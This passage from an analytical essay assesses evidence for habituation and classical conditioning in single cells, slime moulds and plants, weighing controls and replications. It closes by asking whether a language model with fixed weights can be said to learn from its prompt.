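Suppose that a cell has only one memory variable, $x$, and that this determines its probability of contracting, $y$. If the taps and the intervals between them are always the same, the memory just before one tap determines the memory just before the next:

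$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k), \qquad y_k = G(x_k).$$

If each value of $y$ also corresponds to just one value of $x$, then

$$y_{k+1} = G\big(F(G^{-1}(y_k))\big),$$

so the present response alone determines the next one. In the worked example of the minimal model, the responses were 1.00, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53. If that model rests until its response is back to 0.67 and the pulses then resume, the next response has to be 0.57, as it was the first time. The second series is simply the first with the beginning cut off.

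The preprint makes this argument in continuous time. It plots the speed of the decline against the current probability of contracting, and calls the plot a phase portrait. With one memory, the plots for the two series should overlap wherever they cover the same probabilities. They differed in all 12 conditions. Cells with the same probability of contracting were therefore changing at different speeds in the two series, even though the taps were identical. The preprint's explanation is a second-order memory, $z$, which the first memory feeds and which survives the rest:

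$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, z_k), \qquad y_k = G(x_k, z_k), \qquad z_{k+1} = H(z_k, x_k).$$

The argument works only if each response corresponds to one value of $x$. If cells contract at almost every tap until $x$ crosses a threshold, a rested cell can look fully recovered while $x$ is still well above zero. $x$ will then cross the threshold early in the second series, even without a second memory. The preprint acknowledges that the proof fails for a perfect threshold, and the abrupt switches at one-minute intervals suggest a nearly perfect one. The conditions with longer intervals are better evidence, because their curves were more gradual and the portraits still differed.

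One of the two reviewers had suspected for years that potentiation in Stentor was just incomplete recovery, and the new curves at first seemed to confirm it. The phase portraits changed the reviewer's mind, although one looked odd. It came from cells tapped every two minutes and rested for an hour. The researchers replied that the fitted curve in that condition had a slightly different shape, with $n$ below 1. That explains the anomaly, but it also shows how much a portrait depends on the curve chosen to fit the data. The second reviewer thought readers would need more guidance to follow the conclusions about potentiation. The researchers also promised to make their claims about how potentiation fades less definite.

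Two further results bear on the idea of separate memories. How far a cell recovered was almost uncorrelated with how much faster it relearned (a correlation of −0.07), which suggests that the two depend on different processes. Cells that were slow to habituate the first time showed the largest relative gain in speed (a correlation of −0.51). But the gain is measured as the second $K$ divided by the first, so a large first $K$ makes the ratio small, which counts as a large gain, even if the two series are unrelated. This makes the second result less convincing as evidence that the first memory feeds the second, which is how the preprint interprets it.

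The preprint also supplies the measurement missing from Koshland's work on PC12 cells, recovery after stimulation at different frequencies.

| Time between taps | Taps to get halfway down | Time to get halfway down | Response after an hour's rest, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.0 | 11 minutes | 70% |
| 2 minutes | 11.8 | 24 minutes | 47% |
| 3 minutes | 13.1 | 39 minutes | 33% |

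Cells recovered sooner after frequent taps, as hallmark 4 requires. Neither simple fatigue nor simple adaptation would predict this. The decline in response is harder to classify, because frequent taps produced a faster decline per minute but not clearly per tap. The decline could therefore have depended mostly on the number of taps. However, Rajan and colleagues found faster habituation when taps came 1.2 seconds apart instead of a minute apart.

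### Slime moulds on quinine and caffeine

*Physarum* is one cell with millions of nuclei, and it can spread over hundreds of square centimetres. It crawls by pushing out broad extensions called pseudopods. When it meets a repellent, it slows down and its pseudopods narrow.

In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made slime moulds cross a short agar gel bridge to reach food once a day. The bridge contained quinine for 140 of them, caffeine for 70 and no repellent for 200 controls. On the first day, the controls took about an hour to enter the bridge and another hour to cross it. The quinine group took two and a half hours to enter and four to cross. The caffeine group took almost five hours to enter, then crossed at normal speed. Over the next days, both repellent groups entered sooner and formed broader pseudopods. By the sixth day, their pseudopods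 looked like the controls', but the quinine group still crossed a little more slowly and the caffeine group still entered later.

On that day the experimenters also offered some trained slime moulds the other repellent. Both the quinine-trained and the caffeine-trained groups avoided it as strongly as untrained slime moulds did. A difference in strength between the two repellents could explain this result in one group but not in both. After two days with plain bridges, the quinine group avoided quinine as much as it had on the first day, while the caffeine group had only partly recovered.

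These results rule out fatigue. Boisseau and colleagues say the results also rule out sensory adaptation, but they infer from the specificity that the change occurs in the primary sensors. They suggest that the cell may make fewer receptors for the repellent, or receptors that are harder to activate. Either change would still be a loss of receptor sensitivity, though one that lasts for days. The daily schedule does rule out short-term adaptation, which would have worn off between crossings. The experiment did not test dishabituation, because no slime mould encountered its original repellent again immediately after the new one.

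Later work has reproduced the basic result. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* reports habituation to quinine after four days of the same training.

### Fusion

When genetically identical slime moulds touch, they merge into one. Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, used this to ask whether a trained slime mould could pass on its habituation. They first showed that 120 slime moulds habituated to salted bridges over five days and recovered after two days without salt. They then fused 2,190 trained and 2,190 untrained slime moulds in groups of two to four, covering all 19 possible arrangements, and offered each merged organism a salted bridge. Their index of habituation was the proportion of crossing time saved,

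$$HI = \frac{\bar{T}_U - T_F}{\bar{T}_U},$$

where $T_F$ is the merged organism's crossing time and $\bar{T}_U$ the average for organisms merged from untrained slime moulds only.

Every merged organism with at least one trained member did better than those with none. The pseudopod that reached the food first came from an untrained member 72% of the time. In a further experiment, Vogel and Dussutour separated fused pairs before testing them. After one hour of fusion, the untrained partner still behaved like an untrained organism, but after three hours it was as habituated as the trained one.

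The index rose with the proportion of trained members up to about 40% and then levelled off at 0.47. Vogel and Dussutour argue that this rules out simple dilution, because a half-trained organism would then be only half as habituated, but their argument assumes that the diluted substance's effect is proportional to its concentration. If 40% of the full dose already has the full effect, dilution produces the same curve. The experiment shows that something in the cytoplasm carries habituation from one organism to another, but not that it is anything more than salt.

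### Absorbed salt

In *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019) measured the sodium inside slime moulds that had been fed salt. They cut 20 slime moulds in half and kept one half of each on salted food for six days and the other on plain food. The salt-fed halves then crossed a salted bridge about as readily as a plain one, and contained about ten times as much sodium as the others. The more sodium a half contained, the less it avoided salt. Over three days on plain food, the salt-fed halves got rid of most of the sodium.

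*Physarum* can also dry out and become dormant. Boussard and colleagues dried trained slime moulds on salted paper, stored them for a month and revived them. Of 100 trained samples, 94 crossed a salted bridge within a day, compared with 54 of 98 controls. The dormant slime moulds had kept some of their sodium. Trained slime moulds dried on paper without salt lost part of their sodium, but still contained more than the controls and were less averse to salt.

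In the most direct test, the researchers placed a drop of salt water on untrained slime moulds and waited two hours for them to absorb it. On a salted surface, these slime moulds then spread faster than controls that had absorbed plain water, but they took just as long to put out their first pseudopod. Absorbed salt therefore reproduced one of the two signs of habituation.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, the slime moulds lived on salted food for six days without a break, so they received one long stimulus rather than a repeated one. The researchers also didn't test the salt-fed slime moulds with a different repellent, which would have shown whether they had become tolerant of salt in particular or of harsh conditions in general. Survival figures weakly suggest general tolerance. When Boussard and colleagues revived slime moulds after a year, 224 of 267 controls died, compared with about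 half of the trained ones. The researchers suspect that older dormant slime moulds are less able to withstand the stress of salt, which draws water out of the cell.

### Whether a stored substance is a memory

Absorbed salt seems to fit Ginsburg and Jablonka's definition of memory. The organism takes in salt, retains some of it, and later responds differently because of it. A stored substance can be a memory because every memory has some physical form. In Stentor, that form may be phosphate groups on touch receptors.

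The difference is in how the substance affects the response. A phosphate group is connected with taps only through the cell's chemistry. Enzymes attach it after a tap, and this changes how the receptor works. Salt may instead offset its own effect directly. Boussard and colleagues suggest that sodium outside the cell slows movement by disturbing the voltage across the membrane, and that sodium inside may restore the voltage. Similarly, a sponge that has soaked up water takes up less at the next dip and "recovers" when it dries, but nobody would say it had learned to ignore water. Quanta Magazine (2018) also cautions, in its account of the slime-mould work, that organisms can adapt to changes in their environment without learning.

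The salt results are therefore better described as acquired tolerance, unless something besides the salt also changes. The drop of salt water didn't reproduce the whole effect, which suggests that something else does change. *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* points to the tubes that carry the organism's cytoplasm, which formed a branching tree on the first day of quinine training and a mesh after several days. The paper argues that if only the stored chemical mattered, habituation should remain intact after this network is disrupted, and reports that it did not.

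Nobody has shown that slime moulds store quinine or caffeine, though Boussard and colleagues think they might, because plants accumulate both. For now, the quinine and caffeine experiments, which used separate daily exposures and tested for specificity, are better evidence of habituation than the salt experiments. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* also treats *Physarum* as habituating to quinine, but describes the mechanism as inadequately explored.

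### Mimosa

Research on *Mimosa* is older than most of the work on single cells. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier trace it to Pfeffer, who found that leaflets became less sensitive when he stimulated them repeatedly, and to Bose, who found that they needed a rest before they would fold again. In a 1960s experiment, leaflets that had stopped folding in response to drops of water still folded when a finger touched them. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier take this as evidence against fatigue, but that conclusion holds only if the touch was no stronger than the drop. Applewhite later found that leaflets took longer to habituate when the stimuli were further apart, but this may only mean that they needed a similar number of stimuli whatever the spacing, as *Stentor* did. He could not demonstrate dishabituation.

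The best-known study of habituation in Mimosa is *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, which Monica Gagliano and colleagues published in 2014. They repeatedly dropped the plants and recorded whether the leaves folded. Folding may protect a leaf from being eaten, but a folded leaf catches less light, so a plant that is short of light should gain more by ignoring a harmless drop. As predicted, habituation was stronger and lasted longer in plants grown where light was scarce. Gagliano told Graham (2014) that the plants "remembered one event of one day, one month later", because they still showed the learned response after a month undisturbed in better conditions.

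In 2018 Robert Biegler objected that this was insufficient evidence of habituation. Gagliano and colleagues replied that the 2009 list of hallmarks is only a guide, which researchers keep revising, and that they had used it to study the ecological question of how a plant balances safety against access to light. They are right about the list, but any study of habituation has to rule out fatigue and sensory adaptation, whatever its purpose.

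The effect of light doesn't exclude fatigue. A plant with little energy to spare might also tire sooner, so both explanations predict a stronger decline in poor light. A leaf also needs about 15 minutes to recover, according to Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, so closely spaced stimuli may reach it before it can respond fully again. They add that nobody has tested *Mimosa* over a wide enough range of intervals to separate habituation from sensory adaptation.

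The month-long retention is the strongest part of the case, because ordinary fatigue and adaptation should have worn off by then. It could still reflect a lasting physical effect of rough treatment. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to show that a month later, trained plants fold normally in response to a different but equally strong disturbance, and that untrained plants of the same age still fold when dropped. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, who regard the study as the most comprehensive on habituation in *Mimosa*, called in 2016 for an independent laboratory to repeat it.

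*Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021), a study of wild plants in Costa Rica, suggests another way to tell habituation from fatigue. If leaf folding is a defence against herbivores, the plant should not habituate to real damage, whereas a tired leaf should respond less to harmful and harmless stimuli alike.

### The hallmarks by organism

"Shown" in the table means that experimenters have observed the pattern, which doesn't by itself rule out fatigue or adaptation. "Disputed" means that the results conflict or that it is doubtful whether they demonstrate the hallmark. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described above provides evidence about the hallmark. Stentor's specificity is marked as disputed because the evidence comes from harder taps, which a dulled receptor might still detect.

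| Hallmark | Stentor | *Physarum* | *Mimosa* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declining response | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| 2. Spontaneous recovery | Shown | Shown; partial for caffeine | Shown |
| 3. Potentiation | Shown | Untested | Untested |
| 4. Frequency sensitivity | Shown for recovery; disputed for the decline | Untested | Disputed for the decline; untested for recovery |
| 5. Intensity sensitivity | Shown | Untested | Untested |
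| 6. Subliminal accumulation | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 7. Stimulus specificity | Disputed | Shown for quinine and caffeine | Disputed |
| 8. Dishabituation | Untested | Untested | Disputed |
| 9. Habituation of dishabituation | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| 10. Long-term habituation | Shown for hours | Shown for days; disputed for a month | Disputed |

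## Conditioning in Paramecium, Stentor and pea plants

Researchers have also claimed classical conditioning, which depends on the pairing of two stimuli, in *Paramecium*, *Stentor* and pea seedlings. The quality of the controls in these experiments varies widely.

*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) reviews single-cell experiments, including an older case that shows how a claim of learning can fail. In 1940, French put *Paramecium* in a narrow tube and found that the cells got faster at escaping by swimming downwards. The cells may have learned to associate swimming down with relief from the walls. In 1994, Hinkle and Wood put *Stentor* in tubes with the exit at the top. The cells still swam down more and more often, although this no longer let them escape, so the change did not depend on escaping.

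### Gelber's wire

The psychologist Beatrice Gelber began training *Paramecium aurelia* around 1950, as a graduate student at Indiana University. She wanted to know whether the cells, which eat bacteria, would start clinging to a wire that had repeatedly carried bacteria into their dish.

In experiments published in 1952, Gelber lowered a platinum wire into the culture for 15 seconds at a time, coating it with bacteria every third time. Before and after training, she lowered a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. The count rose in the trained cultures, but not in cultures she left alone between the two tests or in those that received only a clean wire. *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?* (2021) describes her 1957 work, in which a control group received the food without the wire.

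The clean-wire group shows that the cells weren't just getting used to the wire, and a food-only group shows whether bacteria make cells cling to anything they touch. None of these groups was an unpaired control, which would receive both the wire and the bacteria but at separate times.

Gelber also found that cells trained with long gaps between trials still clung to the wire three hours later, while cells trained with short gaps did not. Animals from bees to humans show the same advantage for spaced training. She later reported retention for up to 12 hours, long enough for a *Paramecium* to divide several times. The effect disappeared when she tested the cells in the dark. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* suggests that the cells may have been attracted to the wire's reflection or shadow.

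### Leftover bacteria

The most damaging objection to Gelber's claim was that the coated wire left bacteria in the water. If the bacteria stayed near where the wire went in, hungry cells would gather there whether or not they had learned anything. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Jensen sampled the fluid after training and found many bacteria near the wire's position and few further away. He also suggested that bacteria made the cells stick to surfaces, perhaps by releasing carbon dioxide, but he showed this only for the bottom of the slide, in an experiment without a wire.

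Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the slide between trials. Jensen thought this too gentle to spread the bacteria. She also pointed out that he had used far more bacteria than she had, and had put them into distilled water instead of culture fluid, where there would have been cells to eat them. The amount of steak left in a dish on the floor, she wrote, depends on whether there is a hungry dog in the room. Jensen disliked the analogy. He thought that it credited a blind filter-feeder with a dog's senses, and proposed an earthworm blundering through soil as a better comparison. (Another psychologist, Kellogg, then remarked that worms can learn.)

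Katz and Deterline repeated Gelber's experiment in 1958 and got the same basic result. Then they stirred the culture vigorously between the last training trial and a further test, and the effect vanished. They also got the effect when they ran the whole experiment, not just the test, in the dark, so it is unlikely that the cells recognised the wire by sight. Gelber's own dark test may have failed only because the change from light to dark disturbed the cells.

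Gershman and colleagues propose another interpretation of the stirring result. Stirring spreads bacteria through the dish, so the cells now find food away from the wire. This weakens the contingency between wire and food, and on this view even a cell that had learned would stop clinging.

The result is therefore compatible with learning, but leftover bacteria explain it better. Rescorla's animals received shocks without the tone throughout their training, whereas Katz and Deterline stirred once, after training had ended, so the cells would have had to lose what they had learned almost immediately. An immediate loss would be expected if scattered bacteria were the whole explanation. James McConnell, who worked on learning in flatworms, objected in 1966 that nobody had checked how vigorous stirring affects a *Paramecium*. He wrote that a well-trained rat might not run its maze either if someone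 had just shaken it hard.

Gelber's finding that spaced training produced a stronger effect is better evidence for her interpretation. When trials are far apart, bacteria left by early trials have longer to disperse or be eaten, so leftover bacteria alone should produce a weaker effect. But bacteria also multiply, and a longer session gives them more time to do so.

Exchanging the water would have separated the two explanations. The experimenter would put trained cells in clean fluid and untrained cells in the fluid used for training, then give both groups a clean wire. The change is in the cells if the trained group clings to the wire, and in the water if the untrained group does. The trained cells would need gentle handling, and the experimenter should also move a second trained group in the same way but return it to its own fluid, so that the move itself can't explain a failure to cling.

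### How Gelber's work was received

Most later reviews that mentioned Gelber quickly dismissed her results, though McConnell's was sympathetic. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* still dismisses them, concluding that bacteria near the wire probably explain what she saw. A newspaper reported in 1960 that Gelber had left Chicago, where she had been a postdoctoral researcher, and was starting an institute in Tucson with a $100,000 government contract. Little is known about what happened to the institute. Gelber died in 1991.

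Gershman and colleagues think that Gelber's experiments "convincingly demonstrated" Pavlovian conditioning, and that her critics won largely because biologists did not expect a single cell to be capable of it. There is a precedent for the second claim. Herbert Jennings reported in 1906 that *Stentor roeselii* tries a series of different avoidance reactions when repeatedly irritated. A failed replication discredited him for decades, although it had used a different species, and researchers using the right one confirmed his observations in 2019. Gershman told The Scientist that the idea of learning in unicellular creatures "still doesn't go down well" with some *Paramecium* biologists. Their resistance doesn't make Gelber's finding correct, though, and the water in her dishes remains a problem.

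Gelber's work attracts interest now partly because of how she interpreted it. Neuroscientists usually explain conditioning by changes at synapses, which a single cell lacks. In 1962 Gelber proposed that the memory "must be coded in macromolecules" and that the code might be much the same in a protozoan and a mammal. Ciliates, the group that includes *Paramecium* and *Stentor*, have relatives of several molecules that animals use in learning, including calmodulin and protein kinase C. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* adds that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation that a neural network can. This removes one reason to think conditioning is impossible in a single cell, but experiments still have to establish whether it happens in any.

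### Tone and shock

In 1979, Hennessey and colleagues published an experiment that used a tone and a shock. It avoids the main difficulty with Gelber's work because a shock leaves no food in the water. It also included a better control. According to Gershman and colleagues, cells that received tones and shocks on a truly random schedule did not learn to react to the tone.

Later writers disagree about what this achieved. *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022) states that Hennessey and colleagues showed the effect was not an artefact of sensitization or pseudo-conditioning. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says that neither had been ruled out in what appears to be the same experiment. The first view is right if the random group received as many shocks as the paired group, as the design requires. Shocks that merely made the cells more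 reactive would then have had the same effect on both groups. So would changes in the chemistry of the water, which a critic had suspected in an earlier shock experiment.

This is stronger evidence of conditioning than anything Gelber obtained, and the cells reportedly retained the response for 24 hours. The evidence is still limited, because earlier attempts to condition *Paramecium* with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, and the successful studies seldom explored how the effect varied with timing or strength. In 2006 Armus and colleagues reported that *Paramecium* could associate light with the place where it received a kind of electrical stimulation that attracts it. Their study used a different cue and a different outcome, so it doesn't replicate the tone experiment.

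### Weak and strong taps

There is also an older claim that Stentor can be conditioned. After an experimenter paired light with electric shock, light alone made the cells contract. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* points out that no group received shocks alone, so the shocks may simply have made the cells more likely to contract in response to any stimulus.

In 2026 Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman returned to the question in a preprint, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes the procedure. A device tapped dishes of a few dozen cells each. It delivered a weak tap, which by itself makes few cells contract, one second before a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about as long as a contracted cell takes to extend again. The proportion of cells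 that contracted at the weak tap rose over the early pairs and then fell.

Gershman's argument that this is learning rests on the shape of the curve. Rambler's Russian report *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам* quotes him as saying that the rise and fall do not appear when the weak tap comes alone. The strong taps therefore affect the response, but they could do so without any association, since on the dual-process theory sensitization and habituation together can also make a response rise and then fall.

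Invented numbers make the difficulty plain. Suppose that 20% of cells contract at the first weak tap. Each later tap finds the response 10% lower because of habituation. Sensitization from the strong taps can at most triple the response, and each strong tap brings it halfway from its present level to that maximum. After $n$ pairs, the proportion contracting at the weak tap is

$$P_n = 0.2 \times \left(3 - 2 \times 0.5^{\,n}\right) \times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

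With no strong taps there is no sensitization, and the bracket stays at 1.

| Earlier weak taps | Contracting, if a strong tap follows each weak one | Contracting, if the weak tap comes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 41% | 16% |
| 5 | 35% | 12% |
| 10 | 21% | 7% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% |

The imaginary cells produce the bump, and lose it when the strong taps stop, without connecting anything with anything.

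An unpaired group would distinguish them from cells that had learned. Let $s$ be sensitization and $w$ the strength of an association between the taps. Every strong tap adds to $s$. It adds to $w$ only so far as some trace $c$ of the weak tap is still there when it arrives:

$$\Delta s = \eta_s, \qquad \Delta w = \eta_w\, c, \qquad c = e^{-d/\tau},$$

where $d$ is the gap from the weak tap to the strong one, $\tau$ is how long the trace lasts, and the two $\eta$s are constants. If the trace lasts about five seconds, a one-second gap leaves 82% of it and a 45-second gap leaves about 0.01%. Moving the weak taps away from the strong ones therefore removes the association but leaves the sensitization. Taking the strong taps away altogether removes both, which is why a comparison with weak taps alone can't tell them apart.

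Neither Refractor nor Rambler mentions an unpaired group or a group that received only strong taps before a weak test tap. Without one of these controls, the rise is evidence only that strong taps change the response to weak ones. The later fall doesn't show whether the cells had learned that a weak tap predicts a strong one or were sensitized. If they had learned this, their response to the weak tap might well fade as they habituated to the strong tap, but sensitized cells' response would also fade as they habituated to both.

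If strong taps come every 45 seconds, a weak tap midway between two of them would often arrive while the cell is still contracted and unable to respond. The unpaired group therefore needs longer intervals, and the paired group should have the same intervals so that the two match. With strong taps 90 seconds apart, for instance, one group could receive the weak tap a second before each strong tap and the other could receive it halfway between strong taps.

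The weak tap also makes some cells contract before any training, so this is alpha conditioning. Gershman told Refractor that evidence from other unicellular organisms had been "controversial". That was more cautious than the language he and his co-authors had used about Gelber five years earlier.

### Pea plants in a maze

Several researchers tried to condition plants in the 1960s and 1970s. Most found no conditioning, and those who claimed success lacked adequate controls, according to *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (Markel, 2020). The claim of plant conditioning that attracted attention came from *Learning by association in plants* (Gagliano et al., 2016). Its experiments adapted the timing to the plant, using stimuli of an hour or more and three days of training.

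Each pea seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped plastic pipe, with a fan and a blue light on the arms. Light was the outcome, since seedlings grow towards it, and wind from the fan was the cue. In pilot tests, all 20 seedlings grew towards a light fixed on one arm, while for 30 others with lights on both arms, a fan did not affect which way they grew. In each training session, the fan blew for 90 minutes. The light came on for the last 30 of these and stayed on for 30 more. There were three sessions a day, and the light moved between the arms from one session to the next. For some seedlings the fan was always on the same arm as the light, and for others it was always on the opposite arm.

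On the fourth day, when the seedlings reached the fork, there was no light. Gagliano and colleagues reported that all the control seedlings, which had no fan either, grew towards the arm where the light had last been. The other seedlings had a fan, placed so that, based on their training, it signalled light on the opposite arm. About two-thirds of them grew towards that arm.

In the group trained with fan and light together, Markel compared 13 seedlings that had a fan on the test day with 10 controls ($p = 0.0027$). In the group trained with them apart, the comparison was 13 with 9 ($p = 0.0017$). These p-values are consistent with 8 of 13 seedlings growing where the fan had predicted light in the first comparison and 9 of 13 in the second, with no control growing away from the last light.

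This design guards against sensitization better than the others described here. Both groups received the same amounts of wind and light, so if exposure had merely made the plants more responsive to wind, both groups should have grown in the same direction relative to the fan. Instead, the seedlings tended to grow towards the fan in one group and away from it in the other.

But in both groups the predicted direction was also *away from the last light*. If a fan on the test day disturbs whatever keeps a seedling growing towards where the light was, the seedling will grow into either arm at random, and about half of each group will appear to have learned. Markel calls this "fan-induced amnesia". The low $p$ values don't exclude it, because they compare the seedlings with controls that all grew one way. The result is only weak evidence against random growth, since 17 or more of 26 seedlings would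 grow in the predicted direction by chance about 8% of the time.

### The replication

Markel repeated the experiment with larger groups and stricter blinding. In the original, one of the two experimenters scored the plants while the other, who had set up the experiment, recorded the scores. Markel removed the fans and lights, put the mazes in random order and left the room before an observer with no other part in the experiment did the scoring. A seedling counted only if it had grown more than 5 millimetres into one arm and not at all into the other.

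| Training | Original: fan at test / controls | Original $p$ | Markel: fan at test / controls | Markel's $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm | 13 / 10 | 0.0027 | 61 / 60 | 0.335 |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | 13 / 9 | 0.0017 | 42 / 40 | 0.387 |

The fan made no significant difference in either group. However, the controls showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas Gagliano and colleagues had reported that all of theirs grew towards it. In an extra group trained with moving light and no wind, the 27 seedlings Markel could count split about evenly. Extra groups that met a fan for the first time on the test day showed no clear attraction or aversion to it ($p = 0.17$). These groups couldn't properly test the amnesia explanation, because the seedlings had hardly any growth preference that a fan could disturb.

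Gagliano and colleagues replied in 2020 that the protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. The controls partly support that objection. If light hardly affected which way the seedlings grew, it was a poor stimulus to train them with. Markel concedes that noisy controls make learning harder to detect, but argues that the growth conditions, mazes, training schedule and strength of light and wind all matched the published description. Markel used the Green Arrow variety because the original, Massey Gem, was unavailable, and thinks two closely related varieties are unlikely to differ in whether they can learn, though they might differ in how strongly they respond to light. If the effect depends on a particular lamp or fan, the original paper did not give enough detail for anyone else to reproduce it.

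Noise alone doesn't explain the null result. If only 60% of controls grew towards the last light and 65% of trained seedlings still followed the fan, as in the original study, groups of 60 would show a significant difference about four times in five. Markel's result therefore counts against an effect of the original size in seedlings that had learned. It doesn't show that seedlings would fail to learn from a light to which they responded strongly. The experiment also lost about 40% of its seedlings because they grew too fast or too slowly. That is a large loss, but nobody has suggested how it could have hidden the effect.

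The test would distinguish learning from amnesia if the fan were placed on the arm opposite the last light for both trained groups. Seedlings trained with fan and light together should grow towards the fan, and those trained with them apart should grow away from it. If the fan merely disturbs the seedlings, the two groups will behave alike. If two-thirds of each group followed their training, about 35 usable seedlings per group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Each group would need to start with nearly 60 if 40% drop out again. The experimenter first needs to show that untrained seedlings grow reliably towards a moving light.

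### Comparing the controls

The cases differ most in how they deal with exposure to the outcome alone.

| Experiment | Most useful comparison | Sensitization or pseudo-conditioning | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium*, wire and bacteria | Clean wire only; food only | Partly excluded | Bacteria left in the water |
| *Paramecium*, tone and shock | Truly random schedule | Excluded, if shocks were equal in number | Lack of independent replication |
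| Stentor, light and shock | None with shock alone | Not excluded | Shock may make cells contract at anything |
| Stentor, weak and strong taps | Weak tap alone | Not excluded by this comparison | Sensitization by strong taps |
| Pea, wind and light | Fan and light together or apart | Excluded in its simple form | Disturbance by the fan; failed replication |

The tone-and-shock experiment is most worth repeating because it already has the right kind of control and the procedure is quick. A new version should include an unpaired group as well as a random one. It could also play each cell two tones of different pitch and follow only one with a shock, swapping the tones' roles in half the cells. Each cell would then hear both tones in the same water, so neither jumpiness nor the water could explain a stronger reaction to the tone that preceded the shock. This works only if the cell can tell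 the pitches apart.

Researchers could run the same test on Stentor, using two kinds of weak vibration instead of tones. After training, every cell should receive each vibration alone, at the same interval since its last strong tap. Sensitization fades, so a cell tested sooner might look better trained. The observer scoring contractions shouldn't know which vibration was which. Because Stentor contracts partly by chance, the comparison needs many cells, each tracked individually, so that a few excitable ones don't produce the average on their own.

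## Whether learning requires a change in the system's parameters

Someone could accept every control used in conditioning experiments and still deny that a language model learns from its prompt, because its weights stay the same throughout. This objection doesn't depend on anything the model does. Its steps are:

1. Learning requires a lasting change in the learner.
2. A model's weights do not change while it is in use.
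3. Therefore, in-context adaptation is not learning.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless one adds a further premise, that only the weights could carry the change.

The second premise is true by the definition of frozen weights. The first is false under functional definitions of learning, which concern only behaviour, but Domjan's and Lachman's definitions imply something like it. It is reasonable to grant the first premise here and leave open how long a change must persist to count as "lasting".

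It is less clear what counts as the learner. A file of weights does nothing until a computer runs it. The system that answers "foo" is a running process made up of the weights and the cache, and the cache changes with every token. If the learner is the file, nothing in it changes, but one could argue in the same way that Stentor doesn't learn, because its genome is the same after thirty taps.

The idea that learning requires a change in parameters probably seems natural because people often picture electrical activity in the brain as producing behaviour and separate changes at the synapses as producing learning. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, object that the two are hard to separate by speed. Timing differences of about 20 milliseconds can determine whether a synapse grows stronger or weaker, and neurons can also hold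 a memory in persistent activity. According to Sorek, Balaban and Loewenstein (2013), in *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, most neuroscientists think that associative memory depends on synapses that can settle at several stable strengths. Researchers modelling one second of behaviour could treat such a strength as a fixed parameter, but over a week it can change, so they would need to model it as part of the system's state.

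### Learning with fixed connections

Researchers can test whether learning requires parameter change by giving a system with fixed parameters something to learn. Yamauchi and Beer did this in 1994 with small recurrent networks, whose units feed their outputs back to one another, so activity can continue after an input ends. Blynel reports that these networks learned short sequences of bits through their internal dynamics, with no change in connection strengths.

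Phattanasri and colleagues used a task closer to a conditioning experiment. A simulated animal meets two foods with different smells. In environment A only the first is edible, and in environment B only the second. On each trial the animal smells a food and opens its mouth or keeps it shut. After a delay it receives a positive signal if it acted correctly and a negative signal if it didn't. The environment can switch between trials without warning.

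Three model neurons control the mouth. The state $y_i$ of each one follows

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j+\theta_j) + s_i S + r_i R ,$$

where $S$ is the smell, $R$ is the positive or negative signal, and $\sigma$ converts a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1. The time constants $\tau_i$, connection weights $w_{ji}$, biases $\theta_j$ and input strengths $s_i$ and $r_i$ come to 21 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm chose them over many generations, and they stayed fixed during each animal's life.

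Phattanasri and colleagues worked out how well different strategies could do when the foods and environments come in random order.

| Strategy | What it uses | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Always open, or always shut | Nothing | 50% |
| One fixed response to each smell | Smell | 50% |
| Repeat an action after a positive signal and change it after a negative one | Signal | 50% |
| Change the response to each smell according to past signals | Both | 100% |

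The best circuit scored 99.97% on 500 sets of all possible ten-trial sequences, each with one switch of environment. The score excludes the first trial in each environment, when the animal can only guess. Sensitization couldn't produce this result, because it would change the animal's readiness to open its mouth regardless of the smell, and so would score no more than 50%.

When the circuit has no input, it has two stable resting states, like two valleys in which a ball can settle. In environment A, its activity stays in the first valley, and the smell of the first food makes the mouth open. After a switch to environment B, the same smell makes the mouth open one more time, and the negative signal pushes the activity into the second valley. When the smell next arrives, the mouth stays shut. The smell and all 21 numbers are the same as before, so the different response can only come from where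 the activity was when the smell arrived. Without noise or further input, the activity would stay in the second valley indefinitely, so a change of state can last.

Phattanasri and colleagues also evolved circuits whose connections could strengthen or weaken with use. Every search with four or five neurons failed, and only two of 15 with six neurons succeeded. By comparison, eight of ten searches with three neurons and fixed connections had succeeded. In the best of the plastic circuits, the connections changed as quickly as the neurons' activity and acted more like extra neurons than like a separate learning process. The number of searches was small, and plasticity can help with other problems. Blynel and Floreano compared fixed and plastic networks in *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*. Both kinds of network performed about equally well on two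 tasks, but the plastic networks did significantly better when they had to readjust their links between sensing and movement after evolution had finished.

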